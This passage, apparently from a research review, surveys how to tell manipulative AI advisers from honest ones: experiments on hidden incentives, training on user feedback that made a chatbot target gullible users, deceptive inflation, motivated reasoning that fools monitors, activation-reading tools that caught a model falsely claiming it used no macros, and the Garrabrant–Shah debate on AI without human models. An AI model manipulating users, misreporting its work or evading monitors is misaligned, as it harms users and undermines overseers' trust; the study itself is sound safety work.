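### Predicting who will change their mind

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether labels like these predict influence over real people. They had 1,035 people in Britain and the United States ask GPT-4o for advice on everyday matters such as loneliness, investing and privacy. In four of the six versions, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive and three tactics chosen at random from PUPPET, a list of 17. Some incentives were harmful, such as making a lonely person dependent on the chatbot, and others were meant to benefit the user. Participants rated a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support", before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved up or down by an average of about 16 points out of 100. A harmful incentive doubled the odds that someone would move towards the belief it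 favoured.

The researchers then ran several existing detectors of manipulation and deception on the transcripts. Of nine measures, only a general rating of persuasiveness was reliably related to how far beliefs moved, and the correlation was weak (0.137). The detectors may still be able to find tactics, as Shen and colleagues point out. Honest advice changes minds too, so even a perfect detector of manipulation would not track every change of mind.

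Four language models did better when asked to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the initial rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change ranged from 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model, GPT-4o, was wrong by 14.3 points on average. Guessing that nobody would change their mind would have given an average error of about 15.7 points, and two of the four models did slightly worse. Telling the models about each participant's personality and background made little difference.

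Two trained human raters reached an alpha of only 0.47 when they labelled the tactic in each reply. They agreed much better, at 0.80, about how far the chatbot was pursuing a hidden incentive, although they rated only 17 conversations for this. People may find it easier to see where an adviser is steering someone than to name the tactic, at least when they are looking for a hidden incentive.

### Showing people the tactics

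*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* describes an attempt to use such labels to protect people during a conversation. The researchers adapted the PUPPET chatbot, gave it a harmful hidden incentive, and had 488 Americans ask it for advice. About half used an interface called DISARM, which warned them after the chatbot's third reply that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could see which kind of pressure each reply used and click to see the exact phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive. Their beliefs moved an average of 3.3 points towards the chatbot's goal, compared with 15.3 points for people who saw no labels.

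The labels came from the chatbot, which had to choose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply. The researchers had first tried to label replies from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed moderately well, with a kappa of 0.352 to 0.486 (0 means chance agreement). A language model's labels barely agreed with theirs, with a kappa of 0.010 to 0.106. A company that wanted its chatbot to manipulate customers would presumably not publish the chatbot's plans, so an interface like DISARM would need a much better detector to work outside the laboratory.

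It is also unclear which part of the intervention protected people, because the general warning, the named tactics and the disclosed incentive all came together, and any of them might have been enough. Everyone in the experiment was talking to a manipulative chatbot, so the results can't show whether DISARM helped people pick out bad advice or only made them wary of all advice. A further experiment could test this by adding the same warning to an honest chatbot and measuring how much good advice people reject.

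Participants who saw the labels challenged the chatbot about its motives in only 4.6% of their messages. They disputed its claims roughly six times as often. Knowing about the manipulation lowered their opinion of the chatbot's ethics more than it lowered their intention to follow the advice.

### Three borderline cases

Suppose a pharmacy's chatbot tells a smoker, "Your daughter is six. Smoking makes it more likely that she will grow up without you." The statement is true, and a doctor might say it too. Google DeepMind's definition of an appeal to fear requires exaggerated or invented danger, so the statement should not count as one. But the same list defines an appeal to guilt as making people feel that they are harming others, with no exception for cases where they are, so it may count as that. Under the CogManip rules it looks like emotional blackmail, because it implies that a family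 member will suffer if the user doesn't comply. None of these labels depends on whether the pharmacy wants to help the smoker quit or to sell nicotine patches.

Selective facts cause the opposite problem. Suppose the chatbot recommends the patches and describes only the studies in which they worked best. None of Google DeepMind's eight tactics covers this. In the policy experiments, Gemini had to argue for one side and the cards also presented one side, so the researchers measured manipulation against a one-sided baseline. The PUPPET list includes framing a choice as gains or losses, but it doesn't include omitting evidence. CogManip comes closest, because its rule on posing as neutral mentions filtering information and hiding alternatives. But to apply that rule, a judge must know that the chatbot had already settled on a conclusion.

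Repeated reminders are even harder to judge. If the chatbot asks the man every morning whether he has bought patches yet, it may be doing what he asked or wearing him down. A judge couldn't tell which from any single message, and would need the history and some record of what the man had agreed to. None of the three lists includes persistence as a tactic. Google DeepMind asked participants whether the AI repeated its arguments, and those in the health experiments said it did so a lot, but this didn't count towards the manipulation score. Conversations of four or even ten turns are also too short to show what a daily reminder does to someone over a month.

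The tactics on the three lists differ in what a judge has to know, as set out below.

| What the judge has to know | Examples |
|---|---|
| Only the words | Appeals to guilt, pressure to conform, citing an authority |
| The facts as well | False promises, exaggerated dangers, invented evidence, false scarcity |
| The speaker's plan or aim as well | Flattery used to win trust, posing as neutral, a small concession that prepares a larger request |
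| The evidence the speaker left out | Selective facts |
| Earlier conversations and what the listener agreed to | Repeated reminders |

Tactics that a judge can identify from the wording alone are the easiest to count, but honest advisers use them too. The PUPPET list includes invoking experts to suggest that a choice is correct, such as an assistant saying that leading researchers at Harvard have found an approach most effective. If that is true, the user ought to hear it, and a judge who marks it as manipulation because the wording matches may be wrong. CogManip has a similar rule against avoiding a clear answer for two turns in a row, which could flag an adviser who doesn't know the answer.

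Checking facts would fix some of these mistakes. A judge with access to the research could tell a true claim about Harvard from an invented one, and a real deadline from a false one. It would still struggle to label an accurate compliment or a balanced-sounding summary, because whether these are manipulative depends on why the model chose them.

### What developers do with the scores

Google DeepMind used this method for the manipulation results in Gemini 3 Pro's model card, a public summary of the model's abilities and risks. It also used the method for its report on the model under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI refer to manipulation or related ideas in documents about their own models.

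For a score to affect whether a developer releases a model, the developer has to choose a threshold and decide what to do when a model exceeds it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* provides scores but no threshold, and its results suggest why one would be hard to choose. Suppose a developer refused to release any model that used a listed tactic in more than 10% of its policy replies. Gemini given only a secret goal would pass at 8.8%, and Gemini instructed to use tactics would fail at 30.3%, although the two versions changed people's minds about equally often.

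A limit on efficacy would treat those two versions alike. But it would also count against a model that changed minds by explaining things well, and the developer could make any model look safer by writing more persuasive cards for the comparison group. Limits based on results from finance would be no guide to health, and limits based on results from Britain would be no guide to India.

A developer could instead act only when a model both used many tactics and changed many minds. This rule would let through an honest model that explained things persuasively. It would also let through a model that served a secret goal by choosing which true facts to mention, because the evaluation would detect none of the eight tactics.

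## Telling an honest adviser from a manipulative one when their messages look alike

A model that serves a secret goal by choosing which true facts to mention may send the same message an honest adviser would have sent. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI alignment, raised a version of this problem with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2021. Christiano had imagined a future in which automated filters read his messages first and tell him what effect each one is meant to have. Dai asked him to suppose that an attacker tells an AI assistant to keep talking to Christiano until he believes some ideology and spreads it to his friends, and that the assistant also tries not to set off the filters. Dai then asked how the filters would distinguish this from an ordinary conversation about what is right.

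Dai guessed that a filter could learn what each of Christiano's friends would naturally say and flag anything unusual. But people change their minds, and a friend with a surprising new opinion would look like one an attacker had already manipulated. Dai worried that moral progress would then depend on which opinions the filters predicted and let through.

Christiano said he would rather have the filter evaluate the effects of a message than guess whether the sender is malicious. If the attacker's AI drafts several plausible replies and sends the one most likely to persuade him, an equally capable filter can predict that reply's effect just as well. After a few such replies, it should detect that the errors keep pushing him the same way. But he also said the filter might detect that a reply moves him towards the ideology without being able to tell whether someone picked it for that purpose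 or good reasoning leads there, because only the attacker has seen the rejected drafts. Christiano thought this could happen only when the right conclusion depends on information that other people have and he and his AI lack, but those are the cases in which people tend to want an adviser.

### What a run of recommendations shows

Suppose that an AI adviser helps people choose between two pension funds. Fund A is better for 70% of clients and fund B for the other 30%. An honest adviser always recommends the better fund, and a biased one always recommends A. An observer who starts out thinking that the adviser is equally likely to be honest or biased sees it recommend A once. The probability that it is biased is now

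0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 59%.

If the adviser recommends A to ten unrelated clients in a row, the probability rises to

1 / (1 + 0.7¹⁰) = 97%.

The observer can become 97% confident that an adviser is biased without finding a single false statement. But all of the evidence comes from the possibility that some of these clients needed B. An observer who knows that A is better for a client learns nothing from the recommendation, because an honest adviser and a biased one would both recommend A. One recommendation is enough to tell them apart if the observer knows that B is better, since only the biased adviser would still recommend A. If B were better for only 2% of clients, ten recommendations of A would raise the probability of bias to just 55%, and it would take about 175 to reach 97%.

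A tester can save time by sending the adviser clients who clearly need B, if the tester can identify them. The observer also has to know roughly how often A is better. If A is better 90% of the time, an honest adviser will recommend it ten times in a row about 35% of the time. An observer who sees such a run but believes the figure is 70% will be 97% sure that the adviser is biased. A pensions regulator could probably work out the right figure. In Dai's case, nobody knows how often honest reflection would lead people to the ideology.

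### Misleading one listener in fifty

A biased adviser would be much harder to catch if it were honest with nearly everyone. Suppose it misleads only 2% of its clients, perhaps the ones who seem least likely to check. A random sample of 50 clients has a 36% chance of including none of them (0.98⁵⁰). For a 95% chance of including at least one, an auditor needs 149 clients, and also has to recognise the bad advice. If the auditor spots it only half the time, the number rises to about 300. And if honest advisers also give bad advice to 2% of clients by mistake, counting the bad advice won't distinguish them from the biased one. The auditor would have to find out whether the bad advice goes mostly to people who are easy to mislead.

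Training can produce a policy like this without anyone intending it, as Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users tempted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. Some users rewarded it for encouraging them, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to pick them out and encourage them, while behaving appropriately with almost everyone else.

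After this training, the model scored no worse than the original on standard benchmarks for toxic language and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Comparing its responses to two users whose descriptions differed only in character traits did reveal the change, because the model encouraged the gullible user but not the independent one. Such a comparison can be more informative than a large random sample, but the tester has to guess which trait to change. Williams and colleagues found that the model still targeted users when their descriptions didn't say they were gullible, so it could evidently use other clues.

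Two attempts to prevent the behaviour went partly wrong. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up 75% of the data, but it did improve the benchmark scores. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. But in a setting where a chatbot had to book tickets with a faulty tool, the chatbot stopped falsely saying that the booking had succeeded and learned to talk people out of booking instead, for example by asking about the weather in New York. A traveller discovers the lie when there is no ticket, but someone reading the transcript could easily mistake the question about the weather for helpfulness.

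The users were simulated, the researchers had designed some of them to be exploitable, and the models were small even by 2024 standards. The experiment is good evidence that training on approval can produce selective manipulation, but we can infer little from it about how common this is in the systems people use now.

### Advisers with different aims

Sabour and colleagues tested advisers with different aims on 233 people. Participants considered imaginary purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or imaginary emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best. Participants rated the options, talked to an adviser for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

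All three advisers were versions of GPT-4o. One tried to serve the user's interests. Another had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points if the user ended up preferring one harmful option, 50 for another and none for the best option. The third had the same scoring system plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| | Neutral adviser | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
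| Switched to a harmful option (purchases) | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option (emotional problems) | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the adviser helpful (purchases) | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the adviser helpful (emotional problems) | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of an ulterior motive (emotional problems) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

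(The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two figures.)

Most participants found even the manipulative advisers helpful, and few mentioned an ulterior motive, though nobody asked them about one. Adding the tactics did not lead more people to harmful options. In the shopping scenarios, it may have made the adviser's motive easier to notice, but the difference was about eleven people with the tactics versus five without, in groups of roughly 40, and could be chance.

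The researchers could measure the difference between the advisers because they knew which option was best and had set the hidden aim against it in every scenario. An observer who saw only one participant would learn much less, because participants sometimes switched to a harmful option after neutral advice too. Seeing such a switch would raise the probability that the adviser had a hidden aim from 50% to 68%. The advisers also differed in more than their aims, since the prompts for the two manipulative versions told them to think about the user's emotions and the weaknesses associated with the user's personality.

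### Changing what the adviser stands to gain

An observer who doesn't know which pension fund is better can still test the adviser by changing its incentive. The tester asks for advice about the same client three times, telling the adviser that it will earn a commission on A, then on B, then on neither. An honest adviser should recommend the same fund each time. If the recommendation follows the commission, the tester has learned something about the adviser's aims without having to know anything about pensions. (Causal definitions of intent rely on a similar comparison.)

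A simple version of this test appears in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a formula to its instructions showing that even numbers would earn a reward, Claude almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Someone who saw only the answer "42" would probably think Claude had made a silly mistake. The researchers note that this behaviour is brittle, and checking whether a number is odd is much easier than checking a pension recommendation.

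The test works only if the tester varies the right incentive and the adviser believes the incentive is real. A system that acquired a preference for fund A in training may keep recommending A whatever it is told about commissions, and so would an honest adviser whose client needed A. An adviser that suspects a test can also recommend the better fund until the test is over. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which Claude declined and its written reasoning never suggested that the situation might be a test. But when they translated its internal activity into text, the text described a scenario constructed to manipulate Claude.

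### What training rewarded

Developers also know something about an adviser's likely aims before it says anything, because they chose what to reward in training. Williams and colleagues rewarded their chatbot for users' approval, so anyone who knew this could have predicted that it might flatter users. In Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, an AI safety researcher, explains a more exact way to reason from rewards to behaviour. He and his colleagues study training in which people see only part of what a system did and reward it for how well it seems to have done. Emmons compares such a system to himself as a child, when his parents told him to clean the house and he could sweep the dirt under the couch.

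They call this "deceptive inflation" and define it by comparing the system's policy with the policy that would really be best for the person. A policy is deceptively inflating if

1. it makes the person overestimate the results by more than the best policy would, and
2. it makes the results look better than the best policy would.

Suppose one adviser gives a client the best possible pension advice, which is worth 7 points, and the client rates it at 7. A second adviser gives advice worth 5 points that the client rates at 9. The second adviser meets both conditions, because the client's overestimate rises from 0 to 4 and the rating rises from 7 to 9. A third adviser, whose advice is worth 5 and rated at 6, meets only the first condition. The client still overestimates the advice, but training on ratings would not favour this adviser over the first.

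Emmons and his colleagues proved that if a policy looks as good as possible but isn't the best for the person, it must involve deceptive inflation, "overjustification", or both. Overjustification means doing a worse job in order to look better, like a child who carries a broom through the living room so his parents see him cleaning, when they just want to watch television.

The definition leaves out the system's internal reasoning by design, so it also covers a system that learned a misleading habit by trial and error. But whether a system counts as deceptive then depends on which policy it is compared with. Emmons gives the example of a system that does nothing. People would know more about the phone book if the system read it aloud to them, but hardly anyone would call its silence deceptive. To apply the definition to a real adviser, an auditor would need to know what the best adviser would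 have said and what the client would then have believed. Looking at the reward alone is easier, but it shows only what training encouraged, not what the system learned or which clients it misleads.

### Reading the adviser's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an adviser with a hidden aim might reveal it there. CogManip's judge found tactics in models' private notes that were hard to see in their replies, though those models had been prompted for a strategy. Williams and colleagues let their trained chatbot reason in a hidden scratchpad, and it sometimes wrote openly about manipulating users. But it nearly always justified its harmful replies as good for the user, even when that meant misreading the situation. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They had not used written reasoning in training, so the chatbot had not learned these justifications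 through reward.

*The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) studies this problem in reasoning models trained towards goals that conflicted with rules they were given later. As training went on, motivated reasoning became more common and increasingly fooled the AI monitors reading it. A monitor could correctly flag a violation when it saw only the answer, then approve the same answer after also reading the reasoning. Large reasoning models were about as good as people at spotting motivated reasoning, but developers often use smaller models as monitors because they are faster and cheaper.

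Newer models may also put less of their thinking into words. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops.

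### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe these numbers in words and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. They rewarded the pair when the reconstruction came close to the original. A description that captures more about the numbers should make them easier to reconstruct, so training tends to make the descriptions more informative.

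This method revealed what looks very much like an intention to mislead. During training, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros (stored sequences of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it had not. It gave no reason in its written output, but the descriptions of its internal activity mentioned someone grading the task and described the false line as a way to mislead them. In another experiment, AI auditors investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The auditors that could read such descriptions were better at finding the root cause of the misbehavior, and they could find it without seeing the data responsible.

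The descriptions also contain a lot of mistakes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* points out that the training rewards accurate reconstruction and doesn't require a description to say accurately what the model is thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often contain made-up details of the text the model has just read, though the general theme is usually right. Claims that recur at several points in the text are more likely to be true. But the researchers could check this only for claims about the text, and an auditor wants to know about the adviser's motives.

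Researchers can test a claim about a model's motives by changing the internal activity it describes. In the odd-number experiment, they took descriptions saying that even numbers would earn a reward and changed "reward" to "penalty". They converted both versions back into activations and added the difference to Claude's own. Claude then gave odd numbers more often than before, and more often than after a random change of the same kind. This is strong evidence that the expected reward was influencing the answer. The commission test is similar, but it changes the incentive in the model's instructions instead of inside the model.

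Lindsey writes that the worry about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But even a perfect translation of a pension adviser's activations might leave the auditor with a difficult judgement. If the adviser is thinking about a client's fear of poverty, it may be choosing the fund that protects her best, looking for a way to explain the risks without alarming her, or working out how to frighten her into fund A. The auditor needs to know how that thought affects the recommendation, and Scott Garrabrant, another alignment researcher, is pessimistic about telling such aims apart.

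## The case for AI systems that do not model people

If overseers can't tell a well-meant thought about a client's fears from a manipulative one, they might do better with a system that doesn't think about people at all. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant urge researchers to work more on safe AI designs that don't use human models. They count even a model that only predicts whether people will approve of an outcome as a human model. At the time, most practical work on making advanced AI safe, including work on debate between AI systems, relied on human models.

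MIRI, the research institute where Garrabrant worked, highlighted their advice in its *February 2019 Newsletter*. They recommended deciding early in a design whether to model people, because designers should do it very well to the extent that it is a good idea and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one.

### An independent audit

Suppose a city wants a very capable AI system to design its public transport. Nobody is quite sure that the system is safe, so engineers first run it on data from invented cities, some of them outlandish. It produces reasonable-looking designs with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant think that the city's decision to use it for the real network should depend partly on whether the system models people.

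The engineers want a good design, but they can only check whether a design looks good to them. A system that knows about transport but nothing about engineers will mostly pass this check by producing good designs. A system that also knows what engineers find convincing can pass with bad designs that look good, and it may do so often if these are easier to produce.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose that half of a system's designs are good and that good designs always pass. If f is the chance that a bad design passes, then

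P(good | passes) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × f).

If the system has no information about engineers and its bad designs pass 10% of the time, a design that passes has a 91% chance of being good. If the system has information about what engineers look for and its bad designs pass 80% of the time, the chance is 56%, barely higher than before the check.

Kumar and Garrabrant say the engineers want an independent audit. They compare the problem to an exam. A student who studies the material and then does well has probably learned it. A student who studies past papers may only have learned to pass exams, and a higher score is then weaker evidence of what the student knows. A human model is like a stack of past papers, because it contains information about the people who will do the marking.

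Leaving out the human model doesn't make the audit completely independent. If the engineers reject a flawed design, they will adjust the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant worry less about this because the engineers adjust the system only occasionally, whereas a system that models people could predict, for every design it produces, what will impress the engineers.

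The argument shows that the audit is less informative, but the city also cares how good the designs were to begin with. Passengers are people, so a system that models people may design better networks. If 90% of its designs were good, one that passed would have a 92% chance of being good, even if bad designs still passed 80% of the time. That is about the same as for the system that had no information about engineers. But the city would be relying almost entirely on the system, since the audit would have raised the chance by only two percentage points.

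Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, made a similar objection. He agreed that losing independent audits increases the risk, but thought this mattered far less than building the system to have the right aims. Another reader pointed out that transport is an unusually easy example because travel times and reliability measure its quality without depending on anyone's opinion, and human values in general have no such measures.

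### Three senses of "close"

Kumar and Garrabrant also claim that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". Design space is the range of systems engineers might build. The word "close" could mean several things.

Saying that manipulation and honest explanation lie on a continuum could mean that a small mistake would turn one into the other. The 2019 argument relies on this sense. Engineers may build something slightly different from what they intended, so they want every system similar to the intended one to be safe. If a system knows how people will respond to what it does, a fairly small error in its aims could lead it to use that knowledge against them.

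Something a little like this happened at OpenAI when researchers were training GPT-2 on people's ratings of its writing. A change to the code accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the bug also reversed another part of the calculation, which kept the language natural. OpenAI had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low marks, so the model learned to write nothing else. The model wasn't manipulating anyone, but the error turned information about what people disliked into a target.

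The argument from small mistakes doesn't apply to every system that predicts people. One critic imagined a police data scientist who wants a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve. It would be strange to advise against building it because it is "too close in design space" to a model that commits the perfect crime. A mistake in the simple model would probably just produce bad predictions, because the model doesn't choose actions or pursue goals.

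"Close" could also mean that a system might start manipulating people without any mistake in the code. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated users' ratings did roughly this. Nobody told it to look for gullible users, but it got higher ratings by doing so.

Closeness could also mean that an overseer can't tell modelling people from manipulating them, even if the overseer can partly see inside the system. Garrabrant settled on this sense in a conversation with Shah published in August 2021. He still thought that a system could easily slip from modelling people into manipulating them, but said he didn't mean this by closeness. He guessed that after 20 years of serious work, researchers might be able to distinguish a system having superintelligent thoughts about physics from one thinking about people. He saw no hope of distinguishing a system that is trying to manipulate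 its overseer from one that is thinking about the overseer for legitimate reasons.

These three senses call for different precautions. Careful testing of the code should catch many small mistakes, and better training rewards would make a system less likely to become manipulative. Neither would help an overseer work out what a finished system is doing.

Garrabrant proposed that overseers treat all thoughts about people as out of bounds instead of trying to separate the good ones from the bad. This would rule out a lot of harmless and useful thinking, but he argued that the boundary only has to keep the dangerous thoughts out and leave enough useful ones in.

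For example, suppose an overseer discovers that a system is modeling how impatient one of its users is. If the system is a pension adviser, this is not alarming, since a good adviser would keep the explanation short for an impatient client. If the system designs computer chips and that user is the engineer who checks its work, the modeling is suspicious whatever the reason for it.

One reader restated the idea in terms of strategies, suggesting that good ways of dealing with people change gradually into bad ones, as when honest communication becomes the "dark arts" of persuasion. But if a system's task has nothing to do with people, tricking the judge is a very different strategy from mastering the subject. The reader asked whether this difference would make deception easier to notice.

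Building AI systems that don't model people would help only if overseers could recognise thoughts about people. Garrabrant compared this to checking a credit-scoring system for racial bias. Researchers can test whether an applicant's race can be worked out from the system's internal calculations, and train the system until it can't. He wanted a similar but much better method for detecting thoughts about people. The obvious measure is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing tells you about another. Garrabrant thought it was intractable to calculate and suspected that the right concept doesn't exist yet.

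### Shah's replies

Shah agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its task brings it close to manipulation. But he was much more optimistic about oversight, and he disagreed with Garrabrant about which systems model people.

He described a scale from 0 to 10 for how much a system models people, and argued that a system's place on it depends mainly on its task and much less on the source of its feedback. The two discussed iterated amplification, a method in which people break a hard question into easier ones for an AI to answer, and developers then train a new AI to produce the combined answer directly. Although people are involved throughout, Shah expected an AI trained on questions about transistors to learn mostly about transistors. An AI for sales or marketing would have to learn about people however its developers trained it.

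Garrabrant replied that the people in such a method oversee the process as well as supply answers, and he thought this oversight would bring in much of the richness of being human even if the task didn't. Shah accepted this and said that he had started the conversation with a stronger view. The results of a physics calculation can be right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, but feedback on how a system reached them also contains information about the people giving it. Shah suggested, using numbers he admitted were made up, that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only 1% to a marketing system's. If that is roughly right, overseeing the reasoning undermines Garrabrant's plan most in the technical fields where the plan looks most promising.

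Shah still thought this feedback could be worthwhile. If developers can see how a model reasons, they can favour models that get the right answer for the right reason, and he hoped this would select strongly against treachery. Without the feedback, a system would have to work out for itself how to reason. Garrabrant acknowledged this might produce something alien and hard to understand. He regarded that as a different kind of risk from manipulation, and wanted researchers to work on both because he wasn't satisfied with any existing plan.

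Shah's other main objection was that a useful system needs information about what people want. In a comment on the 2019 article, he described this information in terms of bits, each of which halves the number of things a system might do. If there were about a million possible behaviours and a person wanted one of them, the system would need 20 bits to find it. With only 15, 32 behaviours would remain. A system with enough bits to be really useful would contain a lot of information about people, whether or not it had a separate part labelled "human model". This objection is strong for a personal assistant but weaker for a system that proves theorems, because people can specify that task without saying much about themselves.

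Shah thought a system confined to science and engineering might well be the safer choice if it were only somewhat smarter than people, since it would have to know something about them to trick them. He was much more afraid of a vastly more intelligent version. If it had goals of its own, it might want more resources, start learning about the outside world and quickly come to understand people. With a system trained under human oversight, developers could at least hope to have taught it to help them. Garrabrant said he didn't want to rely on systems without human models forever.

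Garrabrant and Shah both thought that the plan without human models would probably fail. Garrabrant thought there was a small but non-negligible chance that such systems could save the world, and Shah was only a little more pessimistic. They disagreed more about the alternative. Shah expected human oversight to work and thought it more than a hundred times as likely to succeed as the plan without human models, whereas Garrabrant knew of no plan he thought likely to work. Shah did want society to direct AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing. Companies and governments could do this without inventing a new kind of AI.

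### Strong at engineering, weak at psychology

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who helped found the field of AI alignment, had proposed something similar before Kumar and Garrabrant. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on the alignment website Arbital, describes an AI that carries out limited tasks and doesn't model minds in more detail than its designers have approved. It could still understand materials and technology extremely well. But the designers would need to detect reliably whenever the AI was trying to model a person, including when it was modelling something that people had partly influenced, which would presumably include roads, prices and scientific papers.

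A sceptical commenter on the page says it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. The commenter also argues that if an AI seems to be under control but becomes dangerous as soon as it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in some other way. This second point is a good reason not to rely only on keeping an AI ignorant of people. But that ignorance could still be useful, because a system with bad aims may do less damage if it can't deceive the people who might notice those aims.

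In 2020 Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a version called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract technical problems and use tools for inspecting its internals to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. He noted that this might not be enough, because the model could still create other models that reasoned about things outside those problems.

Yudkowsky returned to the idea in 2021, writing that people should want a system that is superhuman at engineering and worse than human at modelling and manipulating people, "if such a thing is at all possible". He suggested that developers could at least avoid training it on tasks that reward modelling people. A system that learns Go by playing against itself only has to find good moves, whereas one that learns to predict human players' moves may benefit from working out what each player thinks the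 other is planning. Predicting large amounts of human writing rewards this skill even more, because people often write about what others are thinking.

He did not expect such a system to be safe by default. He predicted that it would plot against its operators openly, because it wouldn't understand how they would react. This would warn them, but he expected them to misuse the warning. They might train the system until the visible plots stopped, only for the plotting to return when they gave a more capable version harder problems.

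A commenter doubted that designers could keep a general reasoner ignorant of people. Such a system must be able to teach itself new skills, such as repairing a device that nobody has invented yet. If designers removed its ability to manipulate people, it could relearn that ability as it would learn any other skill. It would also have a reason to, because influencing people helps with almost any goal, including earning money. Designers could instead try to control the system's data so that it never learns that people exist, but they would have to prevent every leak, and the commenter couldn't see what important work the system could then do.

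The objection depends on how much the system can find out and how much freedom it has to pursue its goals. However well an AI plays Go, it receives no information about people and learns nothing that would help it deceive them. An AI that runs a laboratory reads papers, orders equipment and writes to suppliers, so it has both the information to build a model of people and a use for one. Another reader argued that technical and manipulative skill might be separable, because some people are exceptionally good at creative technical work and poor at manipulating others. The commenter replied that some of these people dislike manipulation and so never learn it, while others do learn it, using the same general ability they would use to learn to fix an engine. On this view, designers would have to change the system's goals as well as its knowledge.

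### Finding a use for such a system

Kumar and Garrabrant don't consider their case decisive, and they describe several difficulties with it. One is that people have to say what they want the system to do, and they usually leave out something they care about. This is why researchers began designing systems that infer people's intentions. A system that doesn't model people can't infer what they left out. If the city asks for the shortest average journey, it may get a network that skips the poorer suburbs, and the city will have to notice the omission itself.

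An AI system can also pick up information about people without anyone intending it. A transport system is for people, so it is hard to describe the task without describing them. Even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. One reader worried that trying hard to reduce human modelling could produce systems that do less of it, but whose remaining modelling is mostly implicit and harder to understand. That would make oversight more difficult, which is the opposite of what Garrabrant wanted.

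AI systems that do not model people may also struggle to compete with those that do. Imitating human thinking may be the best way to build a capable system, and the useful parts may be hard to separate from information about what people want. Shah expected that systems would usually learn reasoning much more easily from people than without them. He accepted that a specialised system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, could do impressive science, but he would have bet against anyone training a general scientific reasoner that did not learn from people.

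Even if someone built a system that doesn't model people, it isn't clear what people should do with it. Kumar and Garrabrant imagine having a system that can prove any theorem or manufacture things atom by atom, and admit that they don't know how to get from there to a good future. Hubinger thought that cures for major diseases might be reason enough to build one. But he pointed out that a system that can't think about people also can't help align other AI systems with them. It might even speed up the development of more dangerous AI by providing better technology without making anyone better at controlling that AI.

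Garrabrant later said that the idea had failed to catch on mainly because he had no answer when people asked what they should do instead. His most concrete plan was to have a system without human models design a way to turn Jupiter into a computer, and he worried that mentioning it would only draw attention to how unrealistic it was.

Kumar and Garrabrant hoped that research could make advanced AI less likely to develop models of humans by default. They thought a system trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop them than one trained on human text and video. Today's leading models are trained on enormous amounts of human text, so they have already learned a great deal about people, and they retain that knowledge when working on mathematics or code. Developers can still restrict a model to technical tasks and watch for signs that it is using this knowledge.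 This is a weaker safeguard than training a model without the knowledge, because a model that has learned how people think may also be able to hide that it is using what it learned.

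## Whether manipulation is easier to detect in technical tasks

Giving a model technical work may make manipulation easier to detect, even if the model already knows a great deal about people. Technical answers can often be checked without relying on anyone's opinion, which provides the independent audit that *Thoughts on Human Models* asks for. Honest technical work also contains little reasoning about people, so such reasoning stands out. An AI system that calculates the drag on a wing has no obvious reason to consider how its reader will feel, whereas an AI adviser may properly consider a widow's fear of poverty.

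Either reason could hold without the other. A sound proof checker rejects false proofs, whatever an AI system knows about people, so an overseer needn't worry much about what the system was thinking. Conversely, a monitor might catch suspicious thoughts during a physics calculation that nobody knows how to check.

### What a flag means

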